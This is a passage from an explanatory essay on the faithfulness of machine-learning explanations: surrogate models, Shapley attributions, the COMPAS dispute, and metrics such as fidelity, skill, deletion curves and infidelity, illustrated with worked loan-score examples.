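The loan score partly supports this. The applicant at (1, 1) has Shapley values of 2 for income and 1 for repayment record, and might ask what the score would be with a repayment record half as good. Halving the Shapley value for repayment record gives a score of 2.5, but the real score is 2. The applicant could get the right answer by running f again with the new value. Páez objects that trying out inputs is not real counterfactual reasoning and supports only weak generalisations. That matters to a regulator, but it may not matter to an applicant who only wants to know the effect of one change.

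### A model of a model

The economist's question is harder to answer. Oh and Jin describe a chain in which the explanation model approximates the target model and the target model approximates the world. Researchers in medicine, physics, neuroscience and other fields use this chain to learn about the world, assuming that it works if the target model predicts well and the explanation is faithful to that model.

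Oh and Jin argue that these two conditions are not enough, however well a researcher meets them. Researchers test a target model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the target model. Neither test checks whether the target model reaches its predictions in the same way that the outcomes come about in the world.

Suppose two substances in the blood always rise and fall together, but only one of them causes a disease. A model that uses the other can predict the disease perfectly, and a faithful explanation will attribute its predictions to the harmless substance. Improving the model or the explanation won't correct this, but an experiment that changes one substance without the other might.

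So the chain cannot establish how a phenomenon actually works. Oh and Jin allow that it can suggest how the phenomenon might work, but only with outside support, such as an existing theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or the prospect of an experiment. Without that support, a researcher cannot tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data. This limit applies to both surrogates and attributions, and would also apply to a perfect account of a network's internal computation.

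### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong." An explanation model that matched everything the black box computes would equal it, so people could use the readable model and throw the black box away. Any other explanation model misrepresents the black box somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them, or the black box either.

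This argument is strongest against global surrogates, though a user can often find where the outputs differ by running both models on the same case. It is weaker against local surrogates, because a g that matched f exactly around one applicant would still be no use for scoring the next one. It barely applies to attributions. The Shapley values (2, 1) are exactly right for the loan applicant, given the baseline, but a bank could not use them to score other applicants.

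Rudin considers a second problem more important. An explanation model can match the outputs of a black box almost perfectly while using different features. Suppose a target model scores people by age alone and gives 6 points at 20, 2 points at 40 and none at 60. There are two groups of equal size. Half of group B are 20 and half are 60, while half of group W are 40 and half are 60. The best linear surrogate with terms for age and group is

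g = 8 − 0.14·age + 0.6·B,

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. This g accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the scores. It also gives members of group B 0.6 points more than members of group W of the same age, although the target model ignores the group. The true scores fall steeply at first and then level off. A straight line cannot follow that bend, and the group term makes up part of the difference.

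Anyone who can run the target model could expose the mistake by changing a 60-year-old's group and seeing that the score stays at 0. Attributions can go wrong in a similar way. For example, SHAP with the conditional value function can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

A third complaint applies mainly to attributions. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Such a map may show correctly which pixels matter, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see how similar the maps for other labels can be.

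Rudin proposes calling approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, add that anyone who relies on a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But they concede that explanations of black boxes are sometimes useful, for instance when one shows that a network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the image.

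Babic and Cohen (2023) make a similar complaint in the *Minnesota Law Review*, calling explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their explanations after the fact. This criticism fits a surrogate that reaches the same output as the target model in a different way, but it fits occlusion less well, because an occlusion score measures how removing a feature changes the target model's own output.

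### The COMPAS case

Rudin's main example of an explanation model with the wrong features is the one in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They could not see the formula or run it on their own inputs. Instead, they fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether a defendant's score was medium or high rather than low, using race, age, gender, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years.

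The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by about 1.6. For a man aged between 25 and 45 who has no earlier offences, faces a felony charge and is not arrested again, the regression gives an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26 per cent if he is black. ProPublica's widely quoted figure that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score comes from this regression. In the accompanying news story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later arrests, age and gender.

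The regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, and nobody should read it as a description of the COMPAS formula. Arrest within the next two years has a coefficient of 0.686, larger than the one for race, but COMPAS cannot have used that information because the arrests had not happened yet. ProPublica had a good reason to include it: to compare defendants who later behaved alike. Later arrest gets a large coefficient because it is correlated with things that COMPAS does use, and the same could be true of race.

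Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to find out by reconstructing part of the formula. The documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower it. People with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one should therefore have the lowest score for their age, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. They form a curve instead, with the general score falling by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

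The researchers then subtracted this age curve from the scores and trained several models to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race barely improved the predictions. With boosted decision trees, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the table that ProPublica published sorts defendants into three age bands. Much of their criticism still holds because the bands are crude. On their curve, a 26-year-old scores about 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, yet both are in ProPublica's middle band. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a race coefficient could reflect some of that difference.

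The reconstruction does not prove that COMPAS ignores race, either. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. They point out that an accurate model that includes race does not show that COMPAS depends on race; by the same reasoning, an accurate model without race does not show that COMPAS is independent of it. Some questionnaire items, such as one about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, could also stand in for race or poverty.

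Published counts of COMPAS's inputs differ. Rudin gives more than 130. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six, and that the great majority of the others measure a defendant's needs.

ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This is how COMPAS behaved, whatever its formula contains, but what it means for fairness is disputed. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. The difference in error rates remains despite both replies, whereas the claim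 that COMPAS depends on race now has little support.

### Can a false model explain?

Rudin's fidelity argument depends on the premise that a false explanation is a bad one, but scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*.

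The philosopher Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanation models are idealisations of target models. In Sullivan's summary of this argument (*SIDEs*, 2024), methods such as LIME simplify the target model, flag the features that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern. For example, when LIME shows ten words of a long review, its linear model treats the effect of every other word as zero. Those effects are rarely zero, but the simplification shows the reader which words hardly matter. LIME also gives little weight to heavily altered copies of the review, which sets aside patterns that probably do not concern the reader.

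On this view, g does not have to copy the computation of f, just as the gas law does not have to track each molecule. This is a good answer to the complaint about imperfect fidelity, but it does not justify reading the race coefficient as a fact about COMPAS. The gas law leaves out details that make almost no difference, whereas a surrogate that credits race in a model that ignores it adds a dependence the model does not have.

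*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a related case for using post hoc explanations in science, provided they have "bounded factivity" (roughly, truth within stated limits) and are validated empirically. If a heat map linked a diagnosis to one patch of tissue, a doctor could use that as a reason to do a biopsy, but not as a finding. These conditions fit Oh and Jin's view that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world but cannot confirm it.

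Páez also thinks that false models can give understanding, but doubts that surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* considers very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, that lay people can follow. Scientists hope to remove the first kind of idealisation as their computers and mathematics improve, but removing a surrogate's simplifications would only give back the black box. The second kind keeps the true difference-makers and drops or distorts the rest. But many different trees can copy a black box equally well using different features, so copying it well does not show that a tree has found the difference-makers. Machine-learning researchers call this multiplicity the *Rashomon effect*, and the COMPAS models with and without race are an example.

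In Páez's pragmatic alternative, a toy surrogate represents a black box because someone uses it that way, and its value lies in what it helps that person do. One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest used to classify patients by diabetes risk. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but in a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

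This result shows that people can read the tree, but not that they understand the forest. Where the two disagree, someone who reads the tree correctly will be wrong about the forest. Páez's other two examples were trained on case records, not on the outputs of a black box, so they are not really surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It uses only age and past failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests with 64 features. This supports Rudin's position more than it supports surrogates, since a court with such a checklist doesn't need a random forest.

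### Matching every observed output

A purely pragmatic standard is also weak because people can find a misleading explanation useful. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism suggests a stricter standard. On this view, a scientific theory should agree with everything observable, but accepting it does not require believing its claims about unobservable things. By analogy, a surrogate should reproduce all the observed outputs of the target model, and its users should draw no conclusions about the hidden computation.

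Sullivan considers an even stronger test, *map*, which requires g(x) = f(x) for every input x. Few surrogates would pass either test. TREPAN's trees did not match their networks on every test case. Sullivan also cites an experiment in which the best method reached almost 85 per cent agreement and LIME often did worse.

A surrogate can match the model on every observed input and still give a different score for the next applicant. For example, the formula x1 + 2·x1·x2² matches the loan score at all four corners of the square, but at (1, 0.5) it gives 1.5 and the bank's model gives 2.

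The observed-outputs standard would have ruled out the mistake about COMPAS, because even a surrogate that reproduced every score in Broward County would not justify concluding that COMPAS used race. But under this standard, a defendant who asks for the reasons behind a score gets no answer. Rudin's dilemma also remains, because if a readable surrogate matched the black box on every input that anyone cared about, the obvious choice would be to use the surrogate instead.

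The standard is not very useful for judging attributions. The g that SHAP builds from (2, 1) is wrong on two of the four corners, but the applicant asked how 3 points divide between two features, and the errors may not matter for that.

### When does an idealisation deceive?

Sullivan accepts that explanations may contain falsehoods and asks which ones are harmless. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution counted nitrogen from roads only up to five kilometres away, to save computing time, but followed nitrogen from farms much further. Like the gas law, the model contained a deliberate falsehood, but this one overstated the farms' share of the pollution, which was what people wanted to know. RIVM later removed the simplification.

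Sullivan's framework starts with the purpose of the explanation. The next steps are to identify the kind of idealisation, justify it for that purpose, state the ideals behind it and turn them into a testable rule. The last step is to check how users understand the result, since they may not know its limits the way physicists know when the gas law breaks down. A loan applicant who sees a LIME chart, for example, is unlikely to know that it depends on a kernel width.

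Sullivan objects that Fleisher's argument covers only what LIME and similar methods aim to do and does not show that they succeed. *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (Knoks and Raleigh, 2025) also discusses the comparison with idealised models.

One test of whether an explanation succeeds is a rule Sullivan calls *elimination*. If an explanation treats certain features as irrelevant, removing any combination of them from the input should leave the target model's decision unchanged. Unlike the map test, elimination can check a single explanation using the target model itself. It also applies to both surrogates and attributions. Elimination tests the features directly, whereas a surrogate could pass the map test while using the wrong features.

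Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are prone to idealisation failure. The evidence on the map rule is direct, since neither method agrees perfectly with the target model. For the elimination rule, there is only indirect evidence from models that other researchers built to hide their most important feature from LIME and SHAP, and Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests the rule itself. A weaker standard would require a rule to hold only with a certain probability. Sullivan thinks this could be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but not for a person who wants the actual reason for a decision.

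Short explanations are more likely to break the elimination rule than long ones. A LIME explanation that shows ten words of a 300-word review treats the other 290 as irrelevant, though together they may well matter. A complete list of SHAP values usually gives every feature at least a small credit, so it treats almost nothing as irrelevant and satisfies the rule almost automatically. This is no longer true if someone shortens the list to the top few features for display.

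Even a complete list can mislead a reader about which inputs mattered. Suppose the bank's formula were 2·x1 − x2 + 2·x1·x2, with the same baseline of (0, 0), and the bank approved every score of at least 2.5. The applicant at (1, 1) again scores 3 and gets the loan. The Shapley values are 3 for x1 and 0 for x2, because adding x2 first lowers the score by 1 and adding it last raises the score by 1. Removing x2 would lower the score to 2 and the bank would reject the applicant, even though a reader would naturally take the 0 to mean that x2 played no part.

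## How is the faithfulness of a surrogate measured?

A surrogate g makes predictions, so researchers can test it by running it and the target model f on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of formulas for judging explanations, points out that this test is not specific to explanations. It compares two functions, so it would also work on two language models. Any standard measure of fit can therefore serve as a measure of fidelity.

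### Four ways to score agreement

For a classifier, the simplest measure is *label agreement*, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer:

agreement = (1/N) · (number of test inputs x_i with g(x_i) = f(x_i)).

TREPAN's fidelity scores are of this kind. Suppose the bank approves loans that score at least 2.5. Of the four simplified inputs, f approves only 11, which scores 3. The linear surrogate fitted with equal weights, g = −0.5 + 2·z1 + z2, gives 11 a score of 2.5 and the others at most 1.5. It therefore agrees with f on all four decisions, although each of its scores is off by half a point.

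High label agreement is also easy to achieve when one outcome is rare. If a bank's model f rejects 95 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone has 95 per cent agreement. One remedy, included in a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is to compute fidelity separately for each class. The surrogate that rejects everyone then gets 100 per cent on the applicants f rejects and 0 per cent on those f approves.

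For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the *mean squared disagreement*:

D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(x) − f(x))²], with x drawn from μ.

Here μ is the *evaluation distribution*, the distribution of inputs on which the analyst tests the surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of this quantity and has the same units as the output.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses the Brier score to derive a second meaning for D when the outputs are probabilities. The Brier score penalises a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose f gives a borrower a 0.7 probability of default and g gives 0.5. If 0.7 is correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 for f and 0.25 for g. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 between the two forecasts. So D is the extra expected penalty for using g instead of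 f, if f's probabilities are right.

A disagreement of 0.04 may be small or large depending on how much f varies. *R-squared* takes this into account:

R² = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / Var_μ(f),

where Var_μ(f) is the variance of f's output over the test inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always gives f's average output scores 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² to score local surrogates on the altered copies around a case, where a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than a constant.

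Burger's *Target-Model Skill* generalises this by letting the analyst choose what to compare the surrogate with:

skill = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f),

where r is a *reference predictor*. If r is f's average output over the test inputs, skill equals R². A more demanding reference might be a surrogate with a single feature, which would show how much a longer explanation adds.

### Scoring the loan surrogates

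The four simplified inputs, weighted equally, are enough to compare the fitted surrogate with g = 2·z1 + z2, the explanation model that SHAP builds from the Shapley values. The reference predictor always outputs 1, which is f's average output.

| Simplified input | f | Fitted surrogate | Shapley model | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
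| 11 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean squared disagreement | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Skill | | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |

The fitted surrogate ranks first because least squares with equal weights minimises this disagreement. The ranking reverses at the applicant's own string, 11, where the fitted surrogate is wrong by 0.5 and the Shapley model is exact.

Many other tests fall between these two. Suppose each removed feature multiplies a string's weight in the test by r. The fitted surrogate's disagreement stays at 0.25 because all its errors are the same size, while the Shapley model's is 2r/(1 + r)². The Shapley model therefore has the lower disagreement only when r is below about 0.17. A single surrogate's score also depends on the test. The fitted surrogate has an R² of 0.83 on the four corners of the square, but 0.94 on applicants spread evenly over it, because its errors are largest at the corners.

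### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

All these formulas treat the output of f as the correct answer. Guidotti and colleagues accordingly distinguish *fidelity*, how well an interpretable model imitates the black box, from *accuracy*, how well it predicts the outcomes of unseen cases. A surrogate should reproduce the black box's errors as well as its correct predictions.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured both fidelity and accuracy using data on medical insurance costs. A neural network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear regression trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to copy the network had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67. The surrogate's error in predicting costs combines the network's error with the surrogate's departures from the network, and here the two largely added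 up. For someone who wanted a readable formula for insurance costs, the regression trained directly on them would have been a better choice than the surrogate.

The trees that Craven and Shavlik trained to copy networks were more accurate than trees trained on the data. An analyst cannot tell from fidelity alone whether a surrogate has this advantage.

Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices shows that fidelity can stay the same while accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, and a linear surrogate to copy it, on districts in the middle 80 per cent of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth, which neither model was trained on. In the middle range, the network predicted prices much better than the surrogate. In the richest tenth, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate predicted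 prices slightly better than the network. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29, although the network's error barely rose.

### Near the case or across the neighbourhood

The *fitting distribution* supplies the altered copies used to train a local surrogate g, and the *evaluation distribution* supplies the inputs used to test it. Software often uses the fitting distribution for both, so a surrogate can score well on average but badly near the case it is meant to explain.

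Burger tested how large this difference can be, using 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The target model was a small neural network trained to tell the crescents apart. Burger chose 50 points where the network gave the two crescents almost equal probability, between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point, Burger used 3,000 random perturbations to fit a logistic surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. The reference predictor for the skill score was the network's average output on the fitting perturbations.

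| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Disagreement near the explained points was twice the overall figure. A squared disagreement of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical gap of 33 percentage points between the two models' probabilities. The overall score barely reflects this because it is a weighted average of the regional scores, and fewer than 5% of test inputs fell in the inner region. Training the surrogates on the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

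The size of the effect is specific to this set-up. Burger chose points on the class boundary, where a network's output tends to change fastest, and weighted all the perturbations equally, whereas LIME's kernel gives nearer ones more weight. But a user who saw only the overall score of 0.742 could not have known that skill was 0.258 where it mattered.

The width of the region also limits which scores can be compared. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its *coverage*, the range of inputs it is meant to describe. With less coverage, a surrogate of the same complexity can reach higher fidelity. A local surrogate with an R² of 0.95 is therefore no better than a global one with 0.80 unless the user cares only about the smaller region.

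### Testing on people who cannot exist

Random perturbations can also produce impossible inputs. Burger's second experiment used five numerical columns of Adult, a dataset of American census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 altered records by adding Gaussian noise and counted how many broke a physical rule, for example by having a negative capital gain. The share was 72.9 per cent when the noise in each column was independent and 73.2 per cent when the noise preserved the correlations between columns.

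Most of this happens because many people have no capital gains or losses. Gaussian noise makes each of these zeros negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three out of four of these people's perturbed records. Drawing whole records from the person's nearest neighbours in the real data broke no rules.

The 73 per cent figure applies to Gaussian noise on these columns and is not a failure rate for LIME. On a different selection of six columns, which kept age and working hours but left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke the rules in only 0.2 per cent of its records. A separate detector still flagged 36 per cent of the sampler's records as unusual, compared with 10 per cent of real records it had not seen.

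Preserving correlations does help avoid combinations of feature values that are possible but very rare. In breast cancer data, the average radius and average perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. For this pair, independent noise put 66 per cent of altered records in regions with hardly any real patients, compared with 12 per cent for correlated noise. For a weakly correlated pair, both gave about 7 per cent.

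A fidelity score computed on impossible inputs can still be correct. The target model f has an output for a capital gain of −$2,000, and the surrogate g may match it. But the score then mostly measures agreement on people who will never apply, and a surrogate with limited capacity has used that capacity to fit them. Someone who wants to know how f behaves on strange inputs may accept this. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that analysts report which perturbations they used and what constraints kept them realistic, so that readers can judge for themselves.

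### Equal fidelity, different coefficients

More than one explanation can score well, even on a sensible distribution. In a third experiment, Burger trained a random forest on six columns of the Adult dataset and fitted LIME's linear surrogate to it for 250 people, changing only how the altered records were made. One version drew complete records from similar people. Others shuffled some or all of the columns among those records, which breaks the links between features but leaves each column's values unchanged. Burger then tested each surrogate on the 50 real, held-out people most similar to the person it was fitted for.

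| Altered records | Mean squared disagreement | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 0.00642 | – |
| Complete records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

The last column shows how often the most important feature differed from the one in the first row. Shuffling every column changed the top feature for one person in five, while fidelity moved by about 2 per cent. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since redrawing the records alone changed the top feature for 8 per cent of people. The rest come from the shuffling. The fidelity scores give an analyst almost no basis for preferring one list of coefficients to another.

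LIME's own sampler did worse in both respects. It differs from the other versions in several ways, including how far its records lie from the person, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the worse results.

### Fidelity for whom?

An average over all test inputs can also hide differences between groups of people. For example, a linear surrogate matched the age-only target model with an R² of 0.98, but its mean squared disagreement with that model was four times as high in group W (0.16) as in group B (0.04).

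Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each, explained both with LIME, SHAP, a generalised additive model and a small decision tree, and measured label agreement separately for each sex or racial group. These are the results for LIME and the neural network, in percentage points:

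| Prediction | Groups | Worst group below the average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall fidelity was above 85 per cent in every case, so the average did not reveal the gaps in the first two rows. The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can approximate more easily. The group with the worst explanations is not always the smaller one. In the income data, it was 20.6 points behind the other group but only 6.9 below the average, which implies that it made up about two thirds of the records.

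SHAP had no gaps, but this is weak evidence in its favor because the comparison was at the explained case itself, where local accuracy forces SHAP's g to equal f for everybody. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited the explanations to a subset of the features, as people usually do when showing explanations to users.

These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a model for bias. A common check is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap differs from the target's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If g overestimates one group by 0.02 on average and underestimates the other by 0.03, an auditor who relies on g misjudges the target's gap by 0.05. Errors that cancel within each group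 don't affect this check. For example, the surrogate for the age-only model shows the correct gap of 2 points between groups B and W, despite its unequal fit.

Gaps in explanation faithfulness between groups come partly from the data and the target model. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated a disadvantaged group and varied one problem at a time. The gaps grew when the training data left out part of the group's range, when the same features predicted different outcomes in the two groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

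Remedies for these gaps have worked only in some cases. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME's surrogates, giving more weight to the examples the surrogates had got wrong, and this reduced the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets. Training the decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group mostly did not help.

It is less certain how much harm these gaps do. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) suggests that a doctor who relies on explanations could make systematically worse decisions for one group of patients. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy between men and women. But they based the officer's behaviour on parameters measured in user studies of a different task, so the simulation shows what would follow from those assumptions and is not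 evidence about real admissions.

### The same outputs from other features

As Rudin objects, a surrogate can use different features from its target, and this is possible even when fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x1 and x2, that are always equal. The target outputs 1 when x2 is at least 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0. They agree on every input that occurs, so fidelity is perfect, but the surrogate does not use x2, the only feature the target uses.

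Real features are rarely identical, but some are similar enough that a surrogate can substitute one for another and still match its target closely. Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a target model that relied on race and gender, then fitted three sets of if-then rules to its outputs. The set that included race and gender agreed with the target on 98.9 per cent of held-out cases. The two sets that left both out reached 97.3 and 98.2 per cent, because other features carried nearly the same information. The reverse may have happened with the COMPAS regression, which gave race a large coefficient although COMPAS may not use race.

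The missing features changed people's judgement of the model. The researchers showed 41 law students either the target's own rules or one of the three explanations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9 per cent of those who saw the target's rules said yes, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw an explanation that replaced race and gender with past jail terms and missed court dates. The groups were small, about ten people each, but the difference was large.

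A fidelity score can show which of two correlated features the target model uses only if some test inputs break the correlation. Such inputs are rare or impossible in reality, so a realistic evaluation distribution leaves them out. The more closely the test inputs resemble real people, the less the score can show about which feature the target uses. The score cannot show the order of the target's calculations, whatever inputs are chosen.

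## How is the faithfulness of an attribution measured?

Subhash and colleagues note that an attribution by itself gives no way to predict an output from an input. Testing it requires first stating what its numbers imply about f. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the attribution (3, 2) could mean that removing x1 lowers the score by 3 points, that x1 matters more than x2, or only that both features matter. Each claim needs a different experiment. Nobody knows the true attribution for a real black box, so the numbers can't be checked against it.

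Subhash and colleagues sort the tests by how much they require of the attributions. The least strict tests use attributions only to select the top features. Stricter tests require features with larger attributions to have larger effects, and the strictest require each attribution to equal the change in output it represents. Nearly all of the tests alter the input and run f again, so the analyst must choose a baseline.

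### Removing features and putting them back

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests in 2020 for the words that a text explanation highlights:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top features)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top features weakens the prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because those features alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Subhash and colleagues interpret comprehensiveness as a check for whether the explanation includes features that do not matter, and sufficiency as a check for whether it leaves out features that do.

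An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Suppose f is the larger of x1 and x2, both are 1, removing a feature sets it to 0, and the explanation lists only x1. Keeping only x1 leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is perfect, but removing x1 also leaves it at 1, so comprehensiveness is zero. If f is instead x1 times x2, either change reduces the output to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect and sufficiency is as bad as it can be.

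Both tests need a cut-off for how many features count as "top". Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced for images in 2018, avoid this by trying a whole series of cut-offs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the deletion curve as

deletion(k) = f(x with its k most important features set to the baseline).

The score is the area under this curve as k grows, and lower is better because the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from the baseline input and restores the features in the same order, so a higher area is better. For the loan applicant, the average height of each curve serves as the area:

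| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.33 |
| x2, then x1 | 3, 1, 0 | 1.33 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 |

Both curves give better scores to attributions that rank x1 first. The attributions (3, 2), (2, 1) and even (100, −97) all get the same scores because they all rank x1 first and the curves test only the ranking. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which part of a photograph to look at, but not for an applicant who has been told that income was worth 2 points.

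Researchers still rely on these curves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get one faithfulness score per method, and notes that the score can be sensitive to the settings.

### Testing the numbers themselves

*Faithfulness correlation*, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The analyst draws many sets S of the same number of features, sets each to the baseline, and compares the fall in output with the total attribution of the set:

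faithfulness correlation = corr( f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline), Σ φ_i for i in S ).

A correlation of 1 means that the fall in the model's output increases linearly with the total attribution of the removed features. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the score. Adding 5 to every attribution doesn't change it either, because the sets of removed features are all the same size and their totals rise equally. For the loan applicant, with one feature removed at a time, (3, 2), (2, 1) and (100, −97) again all score 1.

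*Sensitivity-n*, from Ancona and colleagues, requires the attributions for every set of n features to add up to exactly the fall in output when those features are removed. If a model's output falls by 3 without the first feature, by 2 without the second, and by 3 without both, the attribution (3, 2) passes when n is 1, and (2, 1) passes when n is 2. No attribution can pass both tests, because values that match the separate falls add up to 5 instead of 3. Subhash and colleagues point out that an attribution can pass for every n only if the model is locally linear, so researchers use the size of the violation as a score instead.

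Yeh and colleagues had introduced a score of this kind, *infidelity*, in 2019. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

The analyst subtracts a random perturbation I from the input. Multiplying each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adding up the results gives the predicted fall in output, φ·I. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better.

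For the loan applicant, only three removals are possible:

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (3, 2) | Fall predicted by (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If the test removes one feature at a time, (3, 2) scores 0 and (2, 1) scores 1. If it removes both at once, (2, 1) scores 0 and (3, 2) scores 4. If the test mixes the two kinds of removal, (2, 1) does better whenever the test removes both features more than one time in five. When the test is equally likely to remove the first feature, the second, or both, a third attribution, (2.33, 1.33), scores 0.44, which is better than 0.67 for (2, 1) and 1.33 for (3, 2).

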